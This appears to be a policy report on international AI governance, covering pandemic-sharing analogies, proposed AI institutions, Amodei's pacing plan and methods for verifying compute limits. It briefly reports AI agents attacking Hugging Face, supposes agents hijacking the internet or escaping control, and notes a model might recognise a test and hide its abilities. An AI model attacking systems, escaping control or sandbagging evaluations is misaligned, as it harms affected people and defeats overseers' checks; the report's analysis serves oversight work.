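| Bans cost half as much | −2 | −2.5 | Reporting |
| Others have an 80% chance of finding the variant | −7 | −8 | Reporting |
| Extra help worth 5, only for countries that report | −2 | −5 | Reporting |
| Vaccines worth 5 for every country, whether or not it reports | −2 | 0 | Silence |

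The numbers are invented. South Africa reported promptly despite facing a situation like the one in the first row. Its own people needed the warning, and its scientists were used to publishing quickly. The last row matters for the influenza framework. The companies' vaccines go to WHO, which distributes them, so a country that withheld a virus might still receive some. This arrangement answers Indonesia's complaint that the system was unfair, but it gives a government much less reason to report a particular outbreak on a particular day.

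The regulations' use of unofficial reports corresponds to the third row, since it makes a government that stays silent more likely to be found out. The restrictions on travel bans would correspond to the second row if governments obeyed them. The fourth row has no real equivalent. The World Bank created an insurance scheme for outbreaks in 2017, but it paid out only after a disease had caused enough deaths and crossed borders, so a country that stopped an outbreak early would have received nothing.

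### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

On 19 May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly approved a Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. The agreement would extend the influenza bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and to tests and treatments as well as vaccines. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production to WHO as it was made, and reserve up to another 10% at affordable prices, according to a summary by Munoz Tellez (2025).

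Governments left the details of the exchange to an annex, which they must finish and adopt before they can begin to ratify the agreement. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the Assembly gave the negotiators another year in May 2026. By then more than 80 countries had proposed standard contracts that would oblige users to share benefits from the moment they received a pathogen or its sequence. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that full contracts at the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies, and encourage users to get their data elsewhere.

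By July, the African countries and the EU had each proposed a design. Under the African countries' plan, the countries that supply samples and raw data would keep control of them, and a manufacturer would have to sign contracts before using them. The EU's plan would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different conditions for different users. Both include binding contracts, a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, and a permanent identifier that links each sample to the sequences made from it. They differ mainly on who controls access and when a company's obligations begin.

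In November, Pakistan's delegate summed up the developing countries' case: "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." Algeria, speaking for the African countries, said that suppliers would never trust a system that guaranteed access but not benefits (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Indonesia spoke for a group of 33 countries that wants fairer terms. China also belongs to this group, although it has so far been unwilling to exchange the evidence it has withheld on COVID-19 for any benefit.

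*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) argues that both sides should focus on the point when a company applies to sell a product, rather than on access to the virus. A manufacturer can often get a virus from another country or its sequence from another database, so controlling access provides little leverage, and tracing which sequence went into a product may be technically impractical. Governments have more power over a company when it needs their permission to sell, and could then require it to supply WHO regardless of where it got the virus. COVID-19 supports the point about access, since companies began designing vaccines from a published genome. But a regulator that imposed this condition would risk delaying a vaccine its own people were waiting for, and the plan would need the governments of the largest markets to take part.

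On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States, the largest of those markets, to withdraw from WHO. The withdrawal took effect a year later. His order cited WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its susceptibility to political influence from its members, and the size of American payments. It also ended American participation in the negotiations on the agreement. In July 2025 the administration rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations as a threat to American sovereignty. American companies can still sign contracts with WHO, but their government has no duty under the agreement to encourage them or to let the doses leave the country.

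The ninth round of talks on the annex ended in November 2026 without a final text. Governments said they still aimed to finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even a finished annex would mainly address Indonesia's problem. To reassure critics worried about national sovereignty, the negotiators included a clause in the agreement saying that WHO cannot order governments to change their laws or policies, including those on travel. Under that clause, WHO could not lift a travel ban on the next country to report a variant.

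## Proposed institutions for sharing evidence

Negotiators of the pandemic annex are still arguing about what a country should get in return for sharing its evidence. Anyone designing an institution for AI has the same problem, and it is harder because a few companies hold most of the evidence. Proposals range from a yearly scientific report to a treaty that would stop the development of more powerful models. Their supporters disagree about who should belong, whether the people who assess the evidence should also make rules, and whether governments can agree on anything important before a disaster.

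### Separate reports for governments and scientists

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought experts together to discuss who should assess AI's risks. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single body could do the whole job. Including every country wins political support but slows the work. Relying on peer-reviewed research protects quality but leaves out the newest information, which companies keep to themselves.

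One proposal calls for two reports, neither of which would recommend policies to governments. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are at the IPCC. Mistrustful governments would have some reason to join because they would help decide what the report covered. Independent scientists would produce a narrower report on advanced AI every year, using published research and data from companies and governments. The host could be the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD, or the International Science Council, which is less geopolitically contentious but has weaker funding.

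Governments followed about half of this advice. Two assessments exist, but the UN panel's members write their report without government approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the discussion of AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The American vote against the panel seems to support the second concern. But a closer role for governments probably would not have kept the United States in, since it is leaving the IPCC after decades of approving its summaries line by line.

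### Certifying countries

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus, much as the existing assessments try to do. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced models, and an AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need to study safety.

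The Safety Project would produce new evidence, since researchers from rival countries could run experiments together on the same model. But companies might refuse to share their most valuable models with the project, and it could draw safety researchers away from companies that need them. The Collaborative offers countries the clearest reason to join because it would reward cooperation with access to models, much as the influenza framework promises vaccines. That access could also spread dangerous abilities.

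*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing standards through an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Its auditors would check whether each government has adequate rules for AI developers and enforces them, as the UN's aviation agency audits governments' oversight of airlines. Certified countries would refuse to import products made using AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. The proposal does not cover military AI.

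A government that fears espionage might accept outside audits of its regulator more readily than foreign inspectors in a laboratory. The auditors would mainly need evidence about the regulator, so China's objection to showing outsiders its model weights would matter less. But a regulator could help domestic companies hide violations, and auditors who never saw a laboratory would have trouble noticing.

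The strength of the trade incentive would depend on how much of a country's AI exports certified countries buy. Suppose, for illustration, that meeting the standards costs a country 4 units a year and that it earns 10 from selling AI products abroad. If certified countries buy 30% of those exports, staying out costs it 3 units, so it stays out. If they buy more than 40%, joining is cheaper. The first members therefore matter a great deal. A scheme that began without the United States and China might never put enough pressure on either, because both also have very large markets at home.

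Certification would attach immediate consequences to evidence, which the Carnegie plan avoids doing. If a country could lose exports because of an audit, its government would dispute the findings, as delegates in Berlin disputed the IPCC's emissions figures. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, a technical centre describes events and each government decides whether to make an accusation. AI auditors could adopt a similar compromise by publishing their findings and letting each member decide whether to restrict imports. That would reduce the political pressure on auditors, but members could then overlook an ally's failings.

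### Who should belong

On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The other signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also reported the signing. Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

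WAICO's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no duty to test models, share results or admit inspectors, and gives no date for it to take effect. A poorer country might join to get help from China and a say in future rules, and would give up little on these terms. A government that distrusts China would learn little about Chinese models by joining, and would expect China, as host, to have the most influence.

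Anthropic's Dario Amodei has favoured a coalition of democracies. The Toda Peace Institute objects that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whichever bloc their government sides with. It also argues that a system that excludes much of the world will struggle to achieve verification and legitimacy. It is clearly right about verification, because democracies cannot inspect Chinese laboratories without China's agreement.

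But not every country necessarily has to belong from the start. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. A coalition of democracies would leave out China's share, and WAICO leaves out the American share. A two-country agreement would be quicker to negotiate, but other countries would bear the risks without any say. They might also see it as a cartel, especially if it limited their access to chips.

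### Agreed prohibitions

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it. More than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts signed it, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House report by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026). The call set a deadline of the end of 2026 for an international agreement with strong enforcement, but governments had not reached one by early December.

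The call would not itself gather evidence. Its suggested prohibitions include letting AI control nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human approval. These would need very different evidence, because control of nuclear weapons depends on what armed forces do in secret, while testers could look for self-copying in a laboratory. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons is similar to the prohibition on AI control, but it has no means of verification. To ban models that help people make biological weapons, governments would have to agree how much a model may improve a novice's chances of making one, because almost any capable model can repeat a textbook.

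The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), a Californian group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, went much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold for a separate tier of models in China's TC260 framework. Members would track AI chips, monitor smaller training runs, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Existing AI applications would remain available.

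A government would join the treaty only if it thought superintelligence was so dangerous that it would rather nobody had it. In the assurance game, a finding of such danger does little to encourage restraint until both sides accept it. The institute acknowledges that there is no political will for its treaty. The cap would also become less effective as developers learned to build stronger models with less computation, which is one reason for the controversial ban on research.

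| Proposal | Evidence and its source | Who would control it | Why a mistrustful government might join |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN report with governments involved | Published research and governments' own data | Scientists and governments together | It helps choose the subjects |
| Annual report on advanced AI | Research, plus data from companies and governments | Independent scientists | It gets expertise it may lack, at little cost |
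| AI Safety Project | Experiments on advanced models | An international research body | Its own scientists take part |
| Certification of countries | Audits of national regulators | An international organisation | It keeps its access to trade and chips |
| WAICO | Not specified in the announcements | Member governments, with China as host | Help with AI and a say in rules |
| Red lines | Tests of models and reports of their use | Left to governments | The bans bind its rivals too |
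| Treaty halting development | Records of chips, training runs and research | A coalition led by the United States and China | It fears superintelligence more than losing the race |

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the creation of better AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his own judgement, and no attack of this kind has ever happened on that scale.

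His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

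Unlike the draft treaty, this plan would allow training to continue. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Evaluators inside a company can examine how it trains models and what goes wrong during training, which a government cannot see by testing a finished model. Such evaluators might have helped OpenAI recognise the July attack sooner. Foreign governments would still depend on what the evaluators were free to publish.

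White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies also signed a statement asking for the means to slow development deliberately. But Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that not every company supports a slowdown, and that one major defector would leave almost as much risk as before. The companies also have not agreed whether to limit models' abilities, the computing power they use for new models, or the share of their resources that goes into development. Some argue that President Trump could obstruct any such deal because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

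Amodei combined this plan with a warning that if China took the lead in AI, it would put the United States and everyone else in "grave danger", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He thought Chinese projects would take the safety risks that American companies were trying to prevent and, if they avoided disaster, could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's use of data centres abroad. Anthropic had argued earlier that democracies must lead in AI and that their main advantage was computing power.

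According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei holds that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. The size of that lead is disputed, with estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier ranging from two to eight months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but even the highest estimate allows less than that. Stricter chip limits might widen the lead. Otherwise, a slowdown that long would require China to slow down too.

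The weakest part of the plan is that it seeks China's cooperation on safety while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, asks what cooperation would look like under those restrictions. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to secure a mutual deal. This can work only if the United States is willing to drop the threat in return, but Amodei wants the chip limits to continue.

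Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry also called in its reply for "open and inclusive" development of AI. Leicht and Singer doubt that Beijing's refusal is permanent, and think it may reconsider as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This seems plausible, because such evidence would not come from a rival with something to gain.

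American critics attacked the plan from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump that winning the AI race is what matters. His objection that the plan helps China is weaker if companies slow by no more than their lead, but nobody knows the lead precisely, and a company that overestimated it would fall behind.

Bauschard thinks the United States must keep up with China but asks what a "lead" would consist of. Having a better model doesn't give a country the capacity to manufacture drones, and China could be behind on benchmarks while using AI in more factories. He also warns that a very large American lead could tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan or American interests before the lead became permanent. This is the security dilemma again, and Amodei's case for chip limits needs an answer to it. Bauschard is less fair when he says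 Amodei assumes China's systems would obey their government, because the passage he quotes considers both the case in which Chinese projects lose control and the case in which they don't.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the U.S. and Chinese governments to discuss slowing AI development at their September talks. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that they start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. The talks instead produced a dialogue and a plan for an incident channel.

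### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree to binding limits under present conditions. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, for instance after AI failures freeze financial markets or a system escapes control. They advise preparing for such a crisis, because the opportunity it creates will pass as public attention moves on. They don't want a crisis, and they call this approach second-best.

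They draw on interviews with crisis experts and on three cases: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, and COVID-19. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when its nature is clear, it harms all the major powers, it involves fields where people already respect technical experts, and institutions are ready to coordinate the response.

Under these proposals, officials would set up back-channels so that rival governments could speak privately in an emergency. Technical experts would build networks beforehand, as cybersecurity specialists have done, so that they knew whom to call. Companies would open emergency lines to their governments and share information that does not affect security or competition. Companies worried about helping their competitors could report incidents anonymously or in aggregate. AI safety institutes would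 get formal powers in a crisis and send joint teams to investigate, starting with allied countries.

Governments would also draft treaties in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 amendment on HFCs, for which an American-led draft was ready years before governments would accept it. Each treaty would consist of separate modules, so that negotiators could use the ones that fitted the crisis. Crossing an agreed red line would trigger a procedure such as mandatory reporting. Governments could draw on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, but they would first have to agree on its main duties and terms.

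Other recommendations are technical. Developers would build circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, and kill switches, which shut it down. Governments could rehearse with simulated emergencies and plan joint investigations to establish who or what caused a real one.

The proposals on companies are the least convincing. Companies have strong reasons to withhold what they know, yet most of the measures Wilkinson and colleagues propose for them are voluntary. The report also proposes emergency powers for governments to demand data, subject to judicial limits. Those powers would apply only to companies within a government's own jurisdiction, so an American investigator would still need the Chinese government's help to get a Chinese company's logs.

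### Do crises lead to agreements?

Chernobyl and this year's attack on Hugging Face can be added to the three cases.

| Crisis | Did governments agree on the cause? | Who was harmed? | What existed beforehand? | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Mainly the Soviet Union and its neighbours | The nuclear agency and its 1985 guidelines | A notification convention in five months |
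| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Largely | All the major economies | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | The Financial Stability Board and tougher rules for banks |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Not immediately | More than 200,000 computers in 100 countries | UN norms from 2015, but no body in charge | Very little |
| COVID-19 | No | Every country | WHO and binding health regulations | Amended regulations and an unfinished Pandemic Agreement |
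| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | The two companies did, within two weeks | Mainly one company | No treaty on AI accidents | None so far |

The 2008 financial crisis is the best evidence for the thesis. Banks failed in many countries at once, officials broadly understood how the trouble had spread, and finance ministers already had forums where they could meet. The tougher bank rules that followed, known as Basel III, now apply in most major financial centres, including those of the United States and China. But poorer countries had little influence over the rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues expect them to have little influence after an AI crisis unless they also prepare.

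WannaCry supports the argument less well. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and led Britain to reorganise its response to cyberattacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues themselves say it produced little international governance. They credit it with clarifying that states should not attack hospitals and similar services, although UN norms against such attacks were already two years old.

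COVID-19 did far more harm than the other four cases but led to little cooperation for its size. Wilkinson and colleagues partly blame the weakness of WHO. Yet WHO had stronger rules in 2020 than the nuclear agency had in 1986, including a 24-hour deadline for reporting outbreaks. Governments disagreed much more about where the virus came from and who was to blame. Chernobyl did the United States little damage, but the Americans still joined the convention, so powers can cooperate without being harmed equally. Agreement about the cause therefore looks more important than equal harm, though five cases cannot prove it.

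Governments have also reached agreements without a crisis. The acid rain convention owed more to Brezhnev's interest in East–West talks than to any sudden disaster, and the amendment on HFCs did not follow a disaster either. Wilkinson and colleagues use the HFC amendment to show the value of having a draft ready, but it also shows that political conditions can change without a crisis.

The first serious AI accident, the attack on Hugging Face, has not brought governments together. It convinced Amodei that the industry had to slow down, but Trump rejected international control of AI two months later. The US and China agreed on an incident channel in September, but they had already planned their AI dialogue in May. The attack is a weak test of whether an accident can lead governments to cooperate, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

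A larger AI crisis might resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis. If a Chinese model helped criminals shut down American hospitals, the harm would be mainly in the United States, much of the evidence might be in China, and each government would have a reason to blame the other. This could lead to new sanctions and a faster AI race. An agreement would be much more likely after an accident that damaged both countries and whose cause each could confirm from its own records.

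Governments that wait are also betting that the first disaster will be bad enough to change minds but leave them able to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a treaty first because it expects no second chance with superintelligence. Governments can start drafting before they settle that argument. The nuclear convention took five months because officials had prepared guidelines the year before, while pandemic negotiators are still working on their annex more than six years after COVID-19 appeared.

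## Proposed methods for checking AI commitments

Governments that sign an AI agreement will each want a way to detect violations by the others. No instrument can detect a training run from another country the way seismometers can detect a nuclear test. Training records would show what a developer did, but they also contain its most valuable secrets. Researchers have therefore designed ways to check AI commitments without requiring developers to hand over their models or data.

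Suppose the United States and China promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the threshold for a separate tier in China's TC260 framework.

### Estimating compute from chips

The compute of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice (their utilisation), and by the time they run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If 100,000 of them run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total is:

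100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about three times the limit, which the chips would pass on day 29. An analyst who knows how many chips a country has can tell whether it could break its promise. But the country might have used those chips for the 90 days to answer customers' questions or train several smaller models. The estimate is also rough, since utilisation of 30% gives 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 50% gives 3.9 × 10²⁶, a difference larger than the limit itself. Inspectors need records to find out how the country used the chips.

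### Counting chips and recording fingerprints

Later designs draw heavily on the one in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It begins with a directory of who owns every AI chip. Governments would track each chip from the factory to its buyer, and owners would report resales. Tracking is feasible because so few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

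The next step is to make each chip record its work. During training, a chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, which change constantly. At random moments, about once every ten days on average, the chip's built-in software would save a copy of those weights for the owner and compute a hash, a short code derived from them. Changing the weights changes the hash, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash, so inspectors can hold it as a fingerprint without learning anything about the model.

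The owner also keeps a full record of each training run, including the training data, the settings and the weights saved at regular intervals. When inspectors find a fingerprint on a chip, the owner must produce a record that explains it. If the record shows a run above 10²⁶ FLOP, or if the owner has no record that matches the fingerprint, the inspectors have evidence of a violation.

Inspectors could find a large run by examining a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 100,000 of them, as in the example above. Over the final 30 days, about 95% of those 100,000 would save at least one fingerprint, so a randomly chosen chip has a 9.5% chance of holding evidence of the run. Inspecting 24 chips gives a 91% chance of finding at least one that does. If the secret run used only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 2,400 for a similar chance.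 Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 then working for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, about twice the number in Shavit's estimate.

An owner could try to fake the records, for example by reporting the run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP as four separate runs, each below the limit, with every run after the first starting from the weights the previous one produced. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known program, so that inspectors can regenerate them and detect a run that started from other weights. The owner could also have to submit a hash of its training data before the run begins, which makes it harder to invent a convincing account of the training afterwards.

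### Recomputing a sample in a shared facility

Inspectors still have to check that the records are true. Rerunning all the training would cost as much as the original run, so they would rerun randomly chosen segments:

1. The owner divides its records into segments and gives the inspectors a hash of each.
2. The inspectors choose segments at random.
3. The owner brings the actual data and weights for those segments to a secure facility that both sides trust and that has no outside connections.
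4. Computers there confirm that the material matches the hashes, repeat the training from the start of each segment, and compare the result with the recorded end.
5. The inspectors learn which segments passed, while the data and weights stay inside.

If 1% of a country's records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, because the chance that all 300 checks miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. These odds are almost the same whether the country has 100,000 records or 10 million. Falsifying 1% of records can matter a great deal, because 1% of a million chips is 10,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days.

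The calculation assumes that the owner submits the hashes before it knows which records the inspectors will choose, that the choice is random, and that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If they recognise only half of them, the chance of finding a false record falls to 78%. If only 0.1% of the records are false, it falls to 26% even with perfect checks. The owner must also have submitted records for all its chips, because inspectors can sample only from the records submitted.

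False records are hard to recognise because tiny differences in hardware prevent a repeated segment of training from giving exactly the same weights. The comparison must therefore allow some margin, which a forger can try to exploit. Shavit noted that researchers had already found ways to fool the earliest methods, and left the design of a secure method as an open problem. *OVIG* (2026) proposes setting the margin from measurements of normal variation. A mathematical proof that the training took place would make repetition unnecessary, but such proofs still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

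In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack, a researcher at Oxford, describes a small demonstration of how data can be kept private during a check. The nonprofit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them without revealing the data to each other. This method also protects inspectors, since a government testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons needs to keep its questions secret.

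The demonstration used confidential computing, in which a chip processes data without letting the machine's operator see it. Companies designed this for commercial use, and Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial AI models. But he warns against relying on it to keep out the United States or China if either tried hard to break in.

### What is ready now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance.

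| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip has run | Governments may not trust the chipmaker |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Nobody has fully solved the analysis |
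| Whistleblower programmes | Secret runs or false records | They depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and activities | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The last three methods could begin with little preparation because they depend on people and existing agencies. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified with the first three methods, but they expect governments to be able to evade them until engineers have built them and tested them by attacking them.

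In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that governments cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. New security features in chips would take several years, because manufacturers must design them and then replace much of the existing stock. Separate devices attached to the network might take only several months to design, build and deploy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches such a device, which would capture all data entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors could later compare it with the declared work.

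The months-long estimate looks optimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that international proposals still relied on tools that did not exist at the necessary standard, including compute meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Engineers have since begun building prototypes. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is making a pilot system that recomputes work from a single rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such tools and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies want to sell this technology, so the published failures will be more informative than the companies' own optimism. Amodo's pilot also covers only one rack, which is far fewer than 100,000 chips. If Amodei is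 right, dangerous groups of agents could appear within 6 to 12 months, before most of this equipment is ready.

### Chips that nobody declared

A government that wanted to cheat would probably use chips the inspectors didn't know about rather than falsify records at a site full of inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the weakest point in the system. Using data from Epoch AI, they report that analysts have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Analysts could probably trace all but roughly a million of the remaining 4.5 million.

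Large hidden data centres are easier to find than small ones because they need more electricity and cooling. The table uses the speed and utilisation from the running example for data centres of different sizes, and compares the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP with the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

| Hidden H100 chips | Power | What gives the site away | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
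|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large power and cooling systems | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too big for the building | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little, since hotels and hospitals have similar equipment | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 290 days |

Inspectors have a reasonable chance of enforcing the higher limit, since a site that could break it within a year would probably show up in satellite images unless its owner disguised it. They have little chance of enforcing the lower limit by looking for buildings, because a single container could break it in under ten months. This is a serious problem for the draft treaty, which would require monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

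Even the encouraging results in the table depend on limited evidence. The estimate that satellites can find sites above 10 MW comes from one open study, whose software missed all four smaller sites in its sample. Deliberate concealment would make the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether states could hide chips in the sea, and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal them. A developer might also spread a run across many small sites. As a precaution, Harack and colleagues assume this will work with little loss of efficiency.

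Supplier records may be more useful than satellites for finding hidden AI chips. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, notes that even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through suppliers who keep records. If governments tracked all new chips from the factory, inspectors would need to find only those already hidden when the agreement began. Those chips would become less useful each year as newer ones outperformed them.

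### Better algorithms and promises about use

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If a new method cuts the requirement by a factor of ten, a model that needed 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 2 × 10²⁵ and becomes legal. Governments could lower the limit to 10²⁵, but a secret run above the new limit would need only a tenth as many chips and be harder to find. Each further improvement would require another reduction to keep covering equally capable models.

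One reply is to restrict the research itself, as the draft treaty would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher acknowledges that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. A research ban looks much harder to police than a limit on compute, because an idea for a better algorithm can fit in an email. Governments could instead base the limit on what a model can do, and test the model inside the shared facility. Such a limit would remain effective as algorithms improved, provided the model did not recognise the test and hide its abilities.

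Promises about how a country uses AI are also difficult to check, because once a model is trained, its owner can copy the weights without leaving a trace and run the model on far fewer chips than training required. Inspectors could adapt the same tools for use inside a declared data centre, for example by checking that its chips run only a model that has passed agreed tests. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews methods for the large commercial services that run models. One method is to read a model's written reasoning, though UK AISI has warned that models are becoming harder to monitor.

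Commitments on military use of AI are the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI weapons to remain limited even after five years of work, because the devices move around and armed forces keep them secret. One such rule is the commitment Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. Inspectors might examine a drone's software, but its owner could replace it after they left.

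### Inspection as a cover for spying

The Soviet government feared in the 1950s that test-ban inspectors would spy, and governments could reasonably fear the same of AI inspectors today. An inspector who counts chips may also see a data centre's security system or learn how a company connects its machines. The inspecting side, in turn, worries that the owner has tampered with the equipment that produces the records.

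Shavit suggests taking selected chips to a neutral site, after removing the parts that store data. Software could do much of the remaining work. Both governments can read a program's full code before it runs and confirm that it reports only the agreed result, but they cannot control what a human visitor remembers. Harack and colleagues also advise countries to build AI data centres away from military sites, so that an inspection does not expose anything else.

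The equipment is a harder problem. China has little reason to trust a monitoring feature inside an American chip, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A network tap can use older, simpler chips, so the two countries could manufacture it together and watch each step. That is another reason to prefer separate devices, even if built-in monitoring would eventually give more precise results.

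### Safety research that rivals could share

Both countries would trust such tools more if their scientists had developed them together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas of research by whether working together would make AI more powerful in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone the chance to do harm.

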